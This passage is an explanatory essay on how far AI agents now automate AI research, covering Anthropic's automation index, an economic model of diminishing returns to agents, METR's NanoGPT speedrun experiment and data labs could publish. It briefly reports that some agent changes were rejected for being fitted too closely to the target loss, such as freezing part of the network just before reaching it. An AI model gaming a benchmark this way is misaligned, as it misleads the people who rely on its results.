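In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best attainable. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters for compounding because a method has to work in large models before it can improve the next generation.

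### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI is not involved. At AL3 it does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works without any human involvement.

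Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could be a threshold effect rather than a jump in Claude's ability, because the index counts a task as AI-led only once Claude can do most of it. The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The larger share at AL3 could increase that speedup, but the index doesn't show by how much.

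In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that were four to eight hours long. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam takes OpenAI's data as evidence that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process.

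Naam's reading and OpenAI's announcement are compatible, because an agent that needs help partway through a task can still save a researcher hours. The data support the claim that agents are useful assistants, but give much less support to the idea that adding more of them would replace researchers.

### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an autonomous agent to a robot picking apples. The robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower part of the tree, while a person is slower but can reach every apple. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

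h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. In the following example, the agent can reach half of the apples and finds those four times as fast as a person does (h = 0.5, r_H = 1, r_A = 4).

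| Amount spent | Left if spent only on people | Left if spent only on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 57% |
| 1 | 37% | 51% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |

The agent is ahead until spending reaches about 0.6. It picks 43% of the apples with the first 0.5 of spending but only 6% with the next 0.5, so two runs pick only slightly more than one.

In this example, the best plan is to spend about 0.27 on the agent and then switch to people, who would have needed 0.41 to get that far alone. After the switch, people make the same percentage progress per dollar as before, so the agent causes a jump in level but doesn't change the slope. A better agent can get further and causes another jump, so frequent releases could still look like smooth acceleration.

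In this model, progress sustains itself only if each generation of agents finds enough new improvements to raise the next generation by more than it was raised itself. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries may also bring new improvements within an agent's reach, which their basic model leaves out. Muon, for example, gave agents a new optimiser to tune.

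Several results fit the pattern of quick gains from simple changes. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried roughly 700 changes to the training of a small language model over about two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not novel research. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of code for training its Gemini models by 23%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-studied problem. Elsewhere they put the figure at about a month, so their estimate is very loose.

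### Six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the idea in July 2026 by having six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun as autonomous agents. They started from record 78, which trained the NanoGPT model in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 on model calls and experiments over five days. METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same speedup.

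METR used its estimate that humans need 16 hours per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then reran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary and an agent that keeps its best result will sometimes keep a lucky one. All the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

| Model | Confirmed speedup | Expenditure horizon | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 |
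|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 | $120 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 | $160 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, which METR knows only roughly. The measured speedups are small and don't depend heavily on that assumption. If human work costs $2,500 per 1% gain, people would have produced Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750, well under the agent's full budget.

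The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to merge, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the model found by timing each step. Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants. He rejected several changes that were fitted too closely to the target loss, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached that target.

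The agents also relied far more on experiments than people do. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Two leading human contributors, who together set 25 records, each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records. One of them told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. METR thinks a better-designed system would cut the agents' costs but probably wouldn't raise the largest speedup they reach.

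Diminishing returns would also explain why agents do so much better on another optimisation test. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. That code had a lot of room for improvement, while dozens of people had already optimised the speedrun. The results on the two tests differ by much more than the gap between the models would suggest. Progress at the frontier probably depends more on problems like the speedrun.

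Cunningham and colleagues take the speedrun results to suggest that spending more on running agents currently adds little to research. That would weaken the second feedback loop, in which AI makes AI researchers cheaper to run. This isn't independent confirmation of the apple-picking model, because Cunningham and Shetty also worked on the METR study.

METR's starting point may have made the agents look worse, because record 78 already included some improvements found by AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the experiment did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR also measured only agents working alone, and a person who supplies the ideas and leaves the testing to agents might do better than either could alone.

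### Faster progress inside Anthropic

If AI had greatly increased research effort, capability should by now be growing faster. Naam sees no sign of this and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The calibration gives a similar range when labour is a third of research effort. The loop would then have to be about 5 times as strong with a fourfold uplift and 11 times as strong with a twofold uplift.

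A more recent METR report, however, found that AI progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". This is the most direct evidence so far that feedback has raised the pace of capability growth, but it is hard to check because it relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal index. In April, the researchers responsible for the identified gains in Mythos Preview had said that AI models did not help significantly.

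The choice of index could explain part of the disagreement. Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, shows the frontier rising at a roughly constant rate since 2024. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while high scores on the ECI depend more on progress in mathematics. He would give Anthropic's index more weight because coding agents matter most for starting a feedback loop. If he is right about how the indices differ, both could be accurate, and the acceleration would be mainly in coding and agent tasks.

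Anthropic's position may also have shifted. In September 2026 it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, but Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. Even a confirmed doubling would not show that growth had become self-sustaining, because feedback with a product of only 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate if outside effort is still growing.

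Those who expect the feedback to strengthen quickly often compare AI research to mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models went from adding numbers unreliably to solving a famous open problem in about three years by combining persistence with superhuman capacity, and that AI research offers similar easy gains. His argument is more plausible for work that takes little compute to check, such as speeding up code, than for methods that must be tested in large models.

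The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required increasing research spending. They also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the three-factor condition already allows for rising difficulty.

### Measurements that laboratories could publish

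Most of the missing data is inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that laboratories could measure and publish, and the main ones correspond to parts of the condition.

| What it would help estimate | Data requested |
|---|---|
| Return to research | Training compute of models since 2024, research staff by role and seniority, and total research spending with an index of input prices |
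| Response of effort to capability | Spending on running AI researchers, a randomised trial of the productivity gained from a more capable model, and the returns to spending on people, agents and both together on real training problems |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Efficiency gains measured at several scales of training compute |
| Whether labour can replace compute | Results from teams given randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute |

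Existing productivity studies mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't. The trial in the second row would instead compare a model with its slightly better successor, because the condition depends on what one more point of capability adds.

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind, including the share of work that Claude leads and the split of research compute between safety and other work. Mint reports that safety took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The calibration instead needs the split of compute between experiments and running AI researchers.

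Randomly assigning staff and compute to teams would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, labour is a poor substitute for compute.
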